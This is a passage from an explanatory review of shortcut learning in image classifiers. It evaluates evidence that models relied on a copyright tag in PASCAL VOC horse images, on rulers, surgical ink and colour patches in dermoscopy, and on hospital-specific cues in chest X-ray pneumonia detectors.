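Lapuschkin and colleagues think the spatial pyramid is part of the reason. If the tag supplies 1% of a picture's descriptors, all in the lower left quadrant, it makes up 1% of the average for the whole picture but 4% of the average for that quadrant. The quadrant has its own entries in the final list, so training can put large weights on them without changing how the model treats the rest of the picture. A later step may also help, although they don't mention it in this connection. The classifier replaces each entry with its square root (keeping the sign), so 0.01 becomes 0.1 while 1 stays 1, which makes weak signals larger relative to strong ones.

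They also blame the training data. The 2007 collection is small and not very diverse, so a cue that happens to occur with a class can look more reliable than it is. The deep network had already learned filters from ImageNet, which is far larger and includes classes for zebras and sorrels (a kind of horse). It therefore had good features for detecting horses, and fine-tuning mostly had to connect them to the new label.

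These explanations are plausible, but none comes from an experiment. One could test them by removing the pyramid from the Fisher vector classifier or by training the deep network from scratch. The two models differ in architecture, pretraining, fine-tuning data and image size all at once. Image size could easily matter for small print. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that a sheep's wool is harder for the network to detect at its lower resolution. They also computed the network's heatmaps on a central crop of each picture, which could cut off part of a tag in the corner.

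It is unclear how often the tag appeared in the deep network's fine-tuning data. The 20% figure is for the 2007 images, but the network was fine-tuned on the 2012 images. If the tag is rarer in those, the network may have ignored it simply because it would have helped little with classification.

Pretraining on ImageNet does not generally protect a network from watermark shortcuts, because ImageNet also contains watermarks, as Li and colleagues showed with cartons. *Mark My Words* (2023) found that Chinese watermarks affect many other ImageNet classes and that all the popular networks it examined were sensitive to them. A network pretrained on ImageNet could therefore bring a watermark shortcut into a new task. The same study found that leaving out the internal features that responded most strongly to watermarks could suppress this reliance in fine-tuned networks without much loss of performance.

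### How the story changed in retelling

Popular accounts usually leave out the type of model. In 2019, a press release about the research from SUTD, a Singapore university where one of the researchers worked, attributed the shortcut to "an AI system" that had won several international competitions. The release was titled *How intelligent is artificial intelligence?* Fraunhofer HHI, the institute where the first author worked, mentioned the tag in a 2025 article, *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*. The article attributes the shortcut to "an image classification model" in a passage about explaining the decisions of neural networks. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD published much the same account.

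The deep network passed the test in the original comparison, though a reader of any of these would naturally conclude that it had relied on the tag. The comparison involved one network and a couple of edited horse images, so it doesn't rule out that deep networks learn such tags.

Fraunhofer HHI also writes that the model identified horses by the watermark and not by the animals. This fairly describes the results for the pictures in the removal test, but most of the horse pictures had no watermark.

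### Water, hurdles and the outside-to-inside ratio

The tag was one of several cues outside the object that the Fisher vector classifier seems to have used. For boats, its heatmaps highlighted the water. Sailing boats that blocked the horizon often counted against "boat", and so did a person who blocked the water. In one picture, though, the masts that crossed the horizon counted in favour. The deep network's heatmaps followed the outlines of the boats.

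Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The Fisher vector classifier predicted "aeroplane", with strong evidence against "boat", whereas the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat in the deep network. The test is useful because the water cue is missing from an unedited photograph, but it is only one photograph, and a wreck differs from an ordinary boat in other ways too.

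The model's other cue for horses was show jumping. Many of the untagged pictures come from tournaments, and the heatmaps highlighted hurdles. When the researchers grouped the heatmaps by similarity, those highlighting hurdles formed a separate group from those highlighting tags. Hurdles would help explain how the model scored 80% with so few tagged pictures. But the evidence for this cue comes only from heatmaps and doesn't include a test of removing hurdles from pictures.

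To compare the use of context across classes, Lapuschkin and colleagues defined an outside-to-inside relevance ratio. PASCAL VOC comes with bounding boxes, rectangles that people drew around each object. Let $P_{\text{in}}$ be the set of pixels inside the boxes for a class, $P_{\text{out}}$ the set of pixels outside them, and $R_p$ the relevance of pixel $p$. Counting only positive relevance, the ratio is

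$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|} \sum_{q \in P_{\text{out}}} R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|} \sum_{p \in P_{\text{in}}} R_p}.$$

The numerator is the average relevance of a pixel outside the boxes, and the denominator is the average inside. A ratio of 1 means that a pixel of background is on average as relevant as a pixel of the object. They computed the ratio for each picture and averaged it over the class. Some of their results, together with the average precision:

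| Class | Average precision, Fisher vector | Average precision, deep network | Ratio, Fisher vector | Ratio, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Chair | 51.92% | 51.04% | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The ratio clearly picks out boats and, to a lesser extent, aeroplanes, where the classifier used the sky. It would not have led anyone to the tag, because horses, at 0.40, have only the eighth-highest ratio of the 20 classes for the Fisher vector classifier.

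One reason is probably that most of the horse pictures have no tag. Suppose that a horse's box covers 40% of a tagged picture, every pixel has some positive relevance, and 70% of the relevance falls outside the box, mostly on the tag. The ratio for this picture is

$$\mu = \frac{0.7/0.6}{0.3/0.4} \approx 1.56.$$

If one picture in five has the tag and a ratio of 1.56, and the other four have no tag and a ratio of 0.2, the class average is (1.56 + 4 × 0.2)/5 ≈ 0.47. Averaging therefore makes a strong shortcut in a fifth of the pictures look like mild use of context in all of them. The researchers found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which show where the relevance is.

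A low ratio doesn't prove that a model uses the right features either. The Fisher vector classifier has a ratio of only 0.25 for sheep because it relies on the texture of the wool, which lies inside the box, and ignores the animal's shape. Boxes are also only a rough guide to where an object is. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that the box around an aeroplane taking off at an angle contains a lot of sky.

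In the table, the deep network also had a higher ratio than the Fisher vector classifier for eight of the 20 classes, including chairs, although mostly by small margins. These results weaken one of Lapuschkin and colleagues' conclusions, that deep networks rely on the object and ignore its context, though it does hold for boats. They attribute the high ratios for indoor objects to chairs, sofas and dining tables often appearing in the same pictures, which makes it hard for a model to learn them separately.

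### Later models on the same pictures

The first deep network ignored the tag, but others might not. In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained VGG16, another convolutional network, on PASCAL VOC 2007. They explained its predictions with a new variant of LRP that is meant to show how certain a heatmap is.

Bayesian LRP uses many slightly different versions of a network instead of one. An easy way to get them is dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random. If dropout stays on after training, each run uses a different random subset of neurons. The researchers computed an LRP heatmap for each version (about 100 are enough) and then took a percentile of the relevance at every pixel. A pixel that is positive in the 5th-percentile map has positive relevance in 95% of the heatmaps.

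In an image of a horse with the copyright tag, the tag stood out even in the 5th-percentile map. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, a follow-up by Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), reported the same result for two pictures of horses. Both papers say this confirms the Clever Hans effect.

That is too strong, because neither study added the tag to a picture or removed it, and a percentile of heatmaps only measures whether the heatmaps agree with each other. In the earlier example, the model's score is the larger of two pieces of evidence, 0.8 from the tag and 0.7 from the horse. LRP gives the tag all the relevance, although removing it only lowers the score to 0.7. Switching off a few neurons might change the two numbers to 0.78 and 0.69, or 0.83 and 0.71, but the tag would still get all the relevance, so the heatmaps would agree perfectly. Averaging heatmaps over many versions of a network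 can filter out random noise, but it does not remove an error that LRP makes consistently.

The result still fits the suspicion that the 2016 network ignored the tag because of its training data, not because it was deep. This network was also deep, but unlike the 2016 one, it was trained on the 2007 pictures, where the tag is known to be common. The explanation remains a guess because the networks and the LRP rules also differed.

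Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, found the tag with a rather different model, an anomaly detector, which is a network that learns what ordinary pictures look like and gives a high score to anything unusual. They used ImageNet pictures as the ordinary ones and PASCAL VOC horses as the anomalies, so a good heatmap should highlight the horses. In some pictures the heatmap highlighted the tag instead, and in others bars, grids and fences.

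This heatmap is better evidence than an LRP map because it is part of the model. The network outputs a 28 × 28 grid of non-negative numbers, which add up to the anomaly score. The researchers enlarge and blur this grid for display. Each number depends only on a 62 × 62 pixel window of the 224 × 224 image. If the cells around the tag hold a large part of the total, that part of the score comes from windows that contain the tag or lie close to it. Covering the tag could change only those cells.

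Liznerski and colleagues, however, did not cover the tag. They chose example images to show the effect and did not report how much of the anomaly score came from the tag across the dataset, or whether a tagged horse image would still count as an anomaly without it.

Their set-up also made shortcuts more likely. A window of 62 pixels is often too small to contain a whole horse but can easily contain a tag or a piece of fence. If the ordinary pictures included any of ImageNet's horses, the detector also had to learn that horses are normal and rely on other differences in the PASCAL VOC pictures, such as a copyright tag.

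## Do skin-cancer classifiers rely on rulers, ink marks and coloured patches?

Doctors can often cure melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, by cutting it out early, so a program that picks out dangerous moles from photographs could save lives. Most such programs work on dermoscopic images, close-ups taken through an instrument that magnifies the skin. Doctors take these pictures during ordinary clinical work, so many also show a ruler or printed scale bar, surgical ink marks, or a coloured patch next to the mole.

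Researchers have tested rulers, ink marks and coloured patches in different ways and on different classifiers, although accounts of shortcut learning tend to mention them together. Most of the results are given as sensitivity, the share of cancers that the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of harmless lesions that it clears. A cue that pushes the output towards "melanoma" lowers specificity, which leads to needless worry and surgery. A cue that pushes it towards "benign" lowers sensitivity, which is worse because people with cancer go untreated.

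### Rulers

The ruler story comes from a team at Stanford that trained a classifier on 129,000 images and found that it did as well as board-certified dermatologists. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the team, told The Daily Beast, apparently in 2017, that the algorithm was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture had a ruler in it. Dermatologists tend to use a ruler only when a lesion worries them, so rulers were correlated with cancer in the data.

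The usual citation for this claim is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (2018), a three-page commentary by Narla, Kuprel, Novoa and colleagues on two letters about such classifiers. Neither the newspaper article nor the commentary's abstract gives a figure for rulers or mentions a heatmap. The claim is best treated as an anecdote from people who knew their model well.

Even if Novoa's description is accurate, it doesn't show that the classifier relied on rulers. Suppose 60% of the lesions photographed with a ruler are malignant, against 20% of the others. A perfect classifier that ignored rulers would still label 60% of the ruler pictures malignant, three times its rate for the rest. To separate the ruler's effect from the lesion's, one has to compare the classifier's results on harmless lesions with and without rulers, or add rulers to pictures that lack them and see whether the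 results change.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier trained on more than 150,000 images, in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They took pictures of 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) and made six more sets by digitally adding a different scale bar to the pictures in each set.

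Without a scale bar, the classifier identified 20 of the 23 melanomas and correctly labelled 94 of the 107 moles as benign. None of the six scale bars changed its sensitivity significantly, but four reduced its specificity from 87.9% to between 0% and 43.9%. At 43.9%, the classifier mistook 60 moles for melanomas, up from 13 without a bar. At 0%, it labelled every mole a melanoma and still missed at least one of the real melanomas.

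These effects are huge, and all of the significant ones are in the direction expected if the classifier relies on rulers. The other two scale bars did not significantly reduce specificity, so pasting an object into the picture isn't enough by itself to cause the effect. But some other foreign object might still have done the same, because the bars came from different manufacturers and presumably looked quite different, and none of the seven image sets contained a meaningless strip of similar size and colour. The use of digital overlays is probably less of a concern. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2021) reports that Winkler and colleagues found no significant difference between superimposed rulers and real ones on the skin.

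It is also uncertain where the association came from. The classifier's training data are proprietary, so outsiders can't count how many of the melanomas in them had a scale bar. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) report a hint from public data in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. While painting over random parts of pictures to check their editing method, they noticed that the melanoma probability sometimes dropped when the edit happened to cover ruler markings. They saw this in only a small number of images, which they came across while looking through outliers. They add that an earlier study had found rulers more often beside malignant lesions in the same collection.

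Some manufacturers' scale bars caused a commercial classifier to give false alarms. This makes Novoa's story more believable, but the experiment tested a different model, so it can't confirm what happened at Stanford.

### Surgical ink

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious lesion with gentian violet, a blue-violet ink, before removal. Winkler and colleagues had already tested the effect of these markings in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). That experiment is cleaner than the one with scale bars because the ink was real. They photographed the same 130 lesions with and without ink on the surrounding skin, producing paired photographs that most tests of shortcuts lack. As a third condition, they cropped the ink out by hand. The classifier was again one approved for sale in Europe, trained on more than 120,000 images.

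| Images | Melanomas caught (of 23) | Harmless moles cleared (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 (95.7%) | 90 (84.1%) | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 (100%) | 49 (45.8%) | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 (100%) | 104 (97.2%) | 0.993 |

The ink raised the classifier's melanoma scores, and false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Small differences in lighting or framing seem unlikely to explain such a large increase.

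The AUC fell much less than the specificity because it measures only how melanomas rank against moles, and in this set both have ink around them. If the ink raised every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC wouldn't change, even as more moles crossed the threshold for "melanoma". Somebody who looked only at the AUC could easily underestimate the effect of ink. In a clinic, where only some lesions have ink, an inked mole could also rank above a melanoma without ink.

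Cropping the inked images raised specificity to 97.2%, well above the 84.1% for the original images without ink, so it must have done more than remove the ink. It also enlarges the lesion and removes whatever else surrounded it. Comparing inked with cropped images therefore exaggerates the effect of the ink, which is better measured by the drop from 84.1% without ink to 45.8% with it.

Heatmaps provided supporting evidence. Winkler and colleagues used plain gradients and found that the ink was associated with the false alarms. This helps because the photographs alone can't rule out that some other difference between the two sessions was the cause. But a gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes to the pixels, and the ink was suspected before anyone made a heatmap. The rise in false alarms would have needed explaining even if the heatmaps had shown nothing.

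The classifier may have learned to associate ink with melanoma from its training images. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common around melanomas in those images, which would make sense if doctors mostly mark lesions they intend to remove. As with the scale bars, outsiders can't check this. Alternatively, the classifier may be confusing ink with a medical sign. Dermatologists look for blue-white areas inside a lesion as one sign of melanoma, and a classifier that had learned this sign too crudely might still rely on blue ink even if it had seen none in training.

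### Coloured patches

The coloured patches, by contrast, make a classifier more confident that a lesion is harmless. They appear in the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a public collection that much research on skin-cancer classifiers depends on. Nauta and colleagues describe them as colour calibration charts, while others call them plasters.

Nauta and colleagues retrieved 21,804 images from the archive. Coloured patches appeared in 8,973 (46%) of the 19,298 images of benign lesions and in none of the 2,506 images of malignant ones. A classifier could therefore have labelled every image with a patch "benign" without making an error.

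They then trained the convolutional network VGG16 with a common method that takes little computation, keeping the filters it had learned from ordinary photographs and adjusting only the last layers. The network flagged a lesion if it gave a probability of cancer above 0.4. It cleared 75.0% of all benign lesions in the test images, but it cleared 99.9% of those with a coloured patch and only 53.7% of those without.

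To find out how much of this was due to the patches, the researchers erased them by inpainting, using a second network to fill the gaps with plausible skin. Erasing the patches pushed the output towards "malignant" in 99.7% of the images, and specificity on these images fell from 99.9% to 78.8%. As a control, the researchers also inpainted random ellipses in pictures that had no patch, which shifted the output only slightly, towards "benign".

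The classifier does rely on the patches, but the removal test supports only about half the effect that the subgroup comparison suggests. The gap between benign images with and without patches was about 46 percentage points, and erasing the patches reduced it by only 21 points. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the patches tend to accompany lesions that are easy to recognise as harmless. Traces of imperfectly erased patches may also account for some of the remaining gap.

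In the more alarming insertion test, the researchers cut coloured patches out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones. They excluded images in which a patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361. The classifier detected 88.6% of these cancers before the edit and 19.1% afterwards. The researchers write that it now missed 69.5% of the cancers it had originally detected, but this understates the effect, because 69.5% is a share of all 361 images. The number of cancers detected fell from about 320 to about 69, a drop of 78%.

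Not all of that drop comes from the shortcut, however. Nauta and colleagues trained a second classifier on images from which they had erased the patches. Erasing patches from the test images hardly changed its specificity (99.9% to 99.3%), but pasting patches next to cancers still cut its sensitivity from 83.9% to 51.2%. This classifier could not have learned that patches go with benign lesions unless some patches survived the erasing. Filling the same spots with artificial skin had no comparable effect, so the drop didn't come from covering useful skin. The most likely explanation, which the researchers also consider, is that a bright coloured object was unlike anything in the classifier's training data and made its output unreliable.

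The second classifier can serve as a rough control. Inserting a patch lowers sensitivity by about 33 points when the classifier could not have learned a link between patches and "benign", and by about 70 points when it could have. This suggests that the shortcut accounts for about half of the larger drop, but the estimate is crude because the two classifiers differ in other ways and the effects may not add up.

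The second classifier was about as good as the first overall, so the patches weren't necessary for its performance.

Anders and colleagues came across the coloured patches when they clustered heatmaps of a network trained on ISIC's 2019 data. Before Nauta's study, Rieger and colleagues (2020) had used explanations in training. As Nauta and colleagues describe it, they penalised the network whenever the explanation of its output gave weight to the region of a patch, and performance improved modestly. They needed to know where the patches were in advance and located them by colour, so the explanations didn't find the shortcut. This kind of training also has a limitation, because a low attribution score on a patch doesn't guarantee that the output would stay the same without it.

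### What can a classifier do without the lesion?

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) hid the lesions behind black shapes, trained networks on what remained of the pictures, and measured how well the networks could still tell melanomas from harmless lesions. Nauta and colleagues credit this study with having already found that skin-lesion classifiers rely on the coloured patches, but it tested everything outside the lesion at once and did not test the patches separately.

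They used 2,594 ISIC images and removed the medical evidence in stages. First they blacked out the lesion along its outline, which left its shape visible. Because an irregular border is a sign of melanoma, they then covered the lesion with a rectangular box. The box still showed the lesion's size, and melanomas tend to be larger, so in the last stage every box measured at least 250 × 250 pixels, about 70% of the 299 × 299 image.

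The networks reached an AUC of 86.3% with the full picture, 77.1% with a box over the lesion, and 71.1% with the large box. For comparison, 157 German dermatologists had scored 67% on a benchmark of 100 dermoscopic images with the lesions in full view. The dermatologists judged different pictures, so the comparison is loose, but Bissoto and colleagues understandably called the result disturbing.

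It is tempting to conclude that rulers, ink and patches supply the missing information. A follow-up by Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, provides a good reason to be careful. They replaced everything outside the lesion with the same neutral background, the average of all the training images, and trained the networks again:

| What is left of the lesion | AUC with the real surroundings | AUC with a neutral background |
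|---|---|---|
| All of it | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Its outline | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| A box | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| A large box | 71.1% | 59.8% |

In the pictures that gave an AUC of 67.0%, a black box hides the lesion and everything else is identical. Only the size, proportions and position of the box can differ, and that is apparently enough to match the dermatologists' score. Black rectangles over the markers on knee radiographs would have leaked the answer in the same way. Even the large boxes leak a little, because some lesions need a bigger box and some lie off-centre.

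The 77% figure therefore combines information from the lesion's surroundings and its size. Restoring the surroundings raises the AUC by 10 points with the ordinary box and by 11 with the large one. But a good part of the performance "without the lesion" probably comes from the lesion's size, which is legitimate evidence.

Performance that comes from the skin around a lesion isn't necessarily due to a shortcut, because, as Bissoto, Valle and Avila point out, that skin may provide real context for the diagnosis. Networks trained on images with the lesion covered, like those trained on chest X-rays without lungs, show what information is available, not how much of it a network trained on full images would use.

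Results on a second collection fit this reading. The networks trained on boxed ISIC images still had an AUC of 71.3% on boxed images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. Quirks of the ISIC archive would be unlikely to help there, and the atlas images contain no patches. The size of a lesion or the state of the surrounding skin could help in both collections.

Bissoto, Valle and Avila also looked for shortcuts by labelling every image in both collections by hand for seven features: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. These features correlated only modestly with malignancy. They considered that the networks might be combining many weak cues, but thought it more likely that the networks relied on cues that people find hard to notice, such as slight differences in equipment or procedure.

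Modest correlations don't clear the visible objects, though. In the larger set of images that Nauta and colleagues used, a patch guarantees that the lesion is benign. Yet the correlation between patches and the label works out at only

$$\frac{8973 \times 2506 - 10325 \times 0}{\sqrt{19298 \times 2506 \times 8973 \times 12831}} \approx 0.30.$$

The products in the numerator use the counts from four groups (benign with a patch, malignant without, benign without, malignant with), and the square root contains the totals for each label and for pictures with and without a patch. The correlation is low because most pictures have no patch, and the absence of a patch is only weak evidence about the diagnosis. A cue can be completely reliable when present and still have a low correlation with the diagnosis, so a table of correlations is a poor way to rule out shortcuts.

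### Training a classifier to ignore the marks

If the marks are known, engineers can try to make a network blind to them. One way is to train it against an opponent. A feature extractor $f$ turns the picture into a list of numbers, a unit $g$ predicts the diagnosis from that list, and another unit $h$ tries to predict from the same list whether the picture contains ink. Leaving out one extra term, the method called Learning Not to Learn solves

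$$\min_{f,\,g}\ \max_{h}\ \big[L_{\text{diagnosis}}(f,g) - \mu\, L_{\text{ink}}(f,h)\big],$$

where each $L$ is an error and $\mu$ sets how much the ink matters. Because of the minus sign, $h$ makes the whole expression larger by getting better at detecting ink, while $f$ makes it smaller by giving $h$ less to work with. If training goes well, $f$ ends up producing features that are good for diagnosis and useless for detecting ink. A related method, Turning a Blind Eye, pushes the predictions of $h$ towards an even split between "ink" and "no ink".

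Bissoto, Valle and Avila applied the debiasing method Learning Not to Learn to all seven artifacts at once and concluded that debiasing methods weren't ready for skin lesions. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei suspected that the seven adversarial classifiers might have interfered with each other, so they dealt with ink marks and rulers separately and compared several methods.

They couldn't use the commercial classifier or its data, so they had to create the problem first. For the ink experiment, they deleted the benign images with ink from the ISIC training data and added many altered copies of the malignant ones. They did the same for rulers. They then tested the networks on the 130 lesions from the ink study, using the original pairs of photographs for ink and adding rulers digitally to the plain photographs. The AUCs, averaged over six training runs, were:

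| Training method | Ink experiment: plain images | Ink experiment: inked images | Ruler experiment: plain images | Ruler experiment: images with rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| A combination of the two | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

The best debiasing method for each mark recovered more than half of the lost performance, with almost no loss on plain images. No method removed the effect completely, and none was best for both marks, although the difference between 0.957 and 0.949 for ink is well within the variation between runs.

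The results are reported in AUC, a measure that made the original ink problem look small. The commercial classifier had an AUC of 0.922 on inked images but still raised false alarms for more than half of the moles. At a fixed threshold, a network with an AUC of 0.957 could do much better or only slightly better.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei added the bias deliberately. Their experiment shows that these methods can weaken a strong shortcut when every training image is labelled for it, but it doesn't show how strongly a network trained on the unaltered ISIC data relies on ink or rulers. When they did use the unaltered data and tested on other collections, they got their best overall results by making the network ignore which instrument had taken the picture, with image size as a stand-in for the instrument. Training the network to ignore ink or rulers as well brought no overall improvement,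 which fits the suspicion that equipment was a bigger problem than visible marks.

### Which cue has the best evidence?

The evidence for a Clever Hans shortcut is strongest for the coloured patches. Anyone can count them in the public archive, and both removing and inserting them changed the output of a classifier trained on those images, across hundreds of pictures. The controls also allow a rough estimate of how much of the insertion effect comes from something other than the learned link. However, the classifier was a research model with most of its layers frozen, so a test on a product that doctors use is still needed.

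The evidence on ink marks ranks second overall, but it is the strongest evidence that a classifier relies on the mark. It comes from a classifier that was on the market and from real photographs of the same lesions with and without ink, which are better evidence of reliance than any edited picture. The training data are missing, however, so it remains a plausible guess that the classifier learned to associate ink with melanoma because the two appeared together in those data.

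The evidence is weaker for rulers than for ink marks or coloured patches, although the ruler story is probably the best known. The original claim came without numbers. The later experiment used digital overlays, only some of which had an effect, on a classifier whose training data are also secret. A learned association probably contributes to the effect of the worst scale bars, but nobody has shown that classifiers treat rulers as a sign of cancer.

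These experiments all used convolutional networks from around 2018 to 2021. How much a classifier relies on a mark depends on both its training data and its design, so a newer dermatology model would need its own test. That test can be inexpensive, since the ink study used 130 lesions, a camera and a marker pen.

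## What do hospital tokens and side markers in chest X-rays show?

The metal tokens that mark left and right on a chest X-ray, and the text such as "PORTABLE" that scanners may print into the image, look different from hospital to hospital. Some hospitals also have far more sick patients than others, so a network that can tell where an X-ray came from can make a good guess about the diagnosis. Most marks on a chest X-ray are not added because of the patient's illness, whereas doctors put ink and rulers beside a mole because the mole worries them.

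*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examined how well pneumonia detectors work at hospitals that supplied none of their training data. Its findings about these detectors come from comparing their scores. The heatmaps of a metal token, for which the study is probably best known, come from a separate network that the researchers trained to identify the hospital.

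### A good score from the hospital alone

The researchers collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Part of this difference is real, because most of the Mount Sinai images were bedside scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labelling also contributed, because the program that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

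A trivial program that ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets an AUC of 0.861 on the two hospitals' pooled test images. It is easy to see why. Let $s$ be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and $t$ the share of all other images that do. The program ranks a random pair correctly if the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other one is from NIH. If both are from the same hospital, the pair is a tie and counts half:

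$$\text{AUC} = s(1-t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[st + (1-s)(1-t)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(s - t).$$

In the full collection, $s$ is about 0.915 and $t$ about 0.201, which gives 0.857.

Zech and colleagues then trained the same type of convolutional network on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai, and from both. The AUCs for pneumonia were:

| Training data | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | Both pooled | Indiana |
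|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images. But within each hospital, it distinguished patients with pneumonia from those without it only about as well as the network trained there alone (0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai, and 0.733 against 0.750 at NIH). Most of the improvement on the pooled images must therefore come from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients.

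That doesn't mean the whole improvement came from a shortcut. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned that pneumonia is rare at NIH, yet it scored 0.862 on the pooled images, higher than on either hospital's images alone. It presumably gave Mount Sinai patients higher scores because they looked sicker, or because bedside scans were associated with pneumonia in the Mount Sinai training images.

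Pooling the data made the internal score of 0.931 misleading, though there is no sign that it made the network worse elsewhere. The score of 0.815 in Indiana was lower, but it was the best of the three scores there. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

### Changing the prevalence on purpose

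The natural comparison mixes up too many things, since the hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and labels as well as in how common pneumonia is. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial cohorts. Each had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and pneumonia always affected 5% of the total. Only the split between the hospitals changed. The column for the hospital alone applies the formula above to each cohort:

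| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When prevalence was equal across the training hospitals, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from those hospitals. As the difference in prevalence grew, its score rose on the training hospitals' images and fell on the Indiana images.

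The last two rows are the most convincing because the researchers had reversed the natural pattern, so that nearly all the pneumonia cases came from NIH. If the network had only been detecting that Mount Sinai patients look sicker, the reversal should have lowered its internal score. The score instead rose from 0.739 to 0.849, so the network had learned to use whichever hospital had more of the disease in its training data.

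The evidence for the losses in Indiana is weaker. The 95% interval for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps widely with the interval for the most extreme one (0.552 to 0.730), and the reported significance tests compare internal with external scores, not the Indiana scores with each other. A loss could also occur because, when 99% of the pneumonia images come from one hospital, the network is trained to recognize pneumonia almost entirely from that hospital's patients and its standard for what counts as pneumonia.

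So these pneumonia networks relied on something that reveals the hospital. Neither the scores nor an external test can identify this cue, which could be the token, the contrast of the image, or the way patients stand.

### What the token heatmaps show

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. A similar network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error in 6,254 bedside scans. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were archived with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

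They then made class activation maps for the hospital network, on a coarse grid of 7 × 7 = 49 regions. In each region $r$, the network has a certain amount of evidence $Y_r$ for each hospital, and the probability that this region alone would assign to NIH is

$$P_r(\text{NIH}) = \frac{e^{Y_r^{\text{NIH}}}}{e^{Y_r^{\text{NIH}}} + e^{Y_r^{\text{Mount Sinai}}} + e^{Y_r^{\text{Indiana}}}}.$$

In a sample of 100 NIH images, the model gave an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions in each image at least a 95% probability of coming from NIH. The count ranged from 21 to all 49. A map of these probabilities would be bright across most of the image and would not single out a token.

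The published heatmaps of single X-rays show something else. For each region, the researchers subtracted the evidence for the other two hospitals from the evidence for NIH, and then subtracted the average over all regions:

$$D_r = Y_r^{\text{NIH}} - Y_r^{\text{Mount Sinai}} - Y_r^{\text{Indiana}}, \qquad \text{map}_r = D_r - \overline{D}.$$

Suppose 48 regions each have evidence of 4 for NIH and −1 for each of the other two, so $D_r$ is 6. The region with the token has 6, −2 and −2, so its $D_r$ is 10. The average over all 49 regions is about 6.1. Subtracting it leaves 3.9 for the token's region and slightly less than zero for the others. The map therefore shows a bright token on an empty background, even though any one of the other regions would have been enough to identify NIH with 98.7% certainty.

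Zech and colleagues openly explain that they subtracted the average to show the most influential features, and they note in the caption that the heatmaps highlight only those. They also write that the token was not necessary for identifying the hospital. It was apparently sufficient, but so was most of the rest of the image, which suggests that the cue was spread over the whole image. However, a region's value also depends on the surrounding pixels, so the values of some regions near the token may partly reflect the token, and nobody covered it to check.

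According to the caption, a model can use such features to predict a disease indirectly when they correlate with how common the disease is. This is reasonable, especially given the cohort experiment. But the heatmaps come from a network whose task was to identify the hospital, and a hospital's own token is a legitimate feature for that task.

### The word PORTABLE

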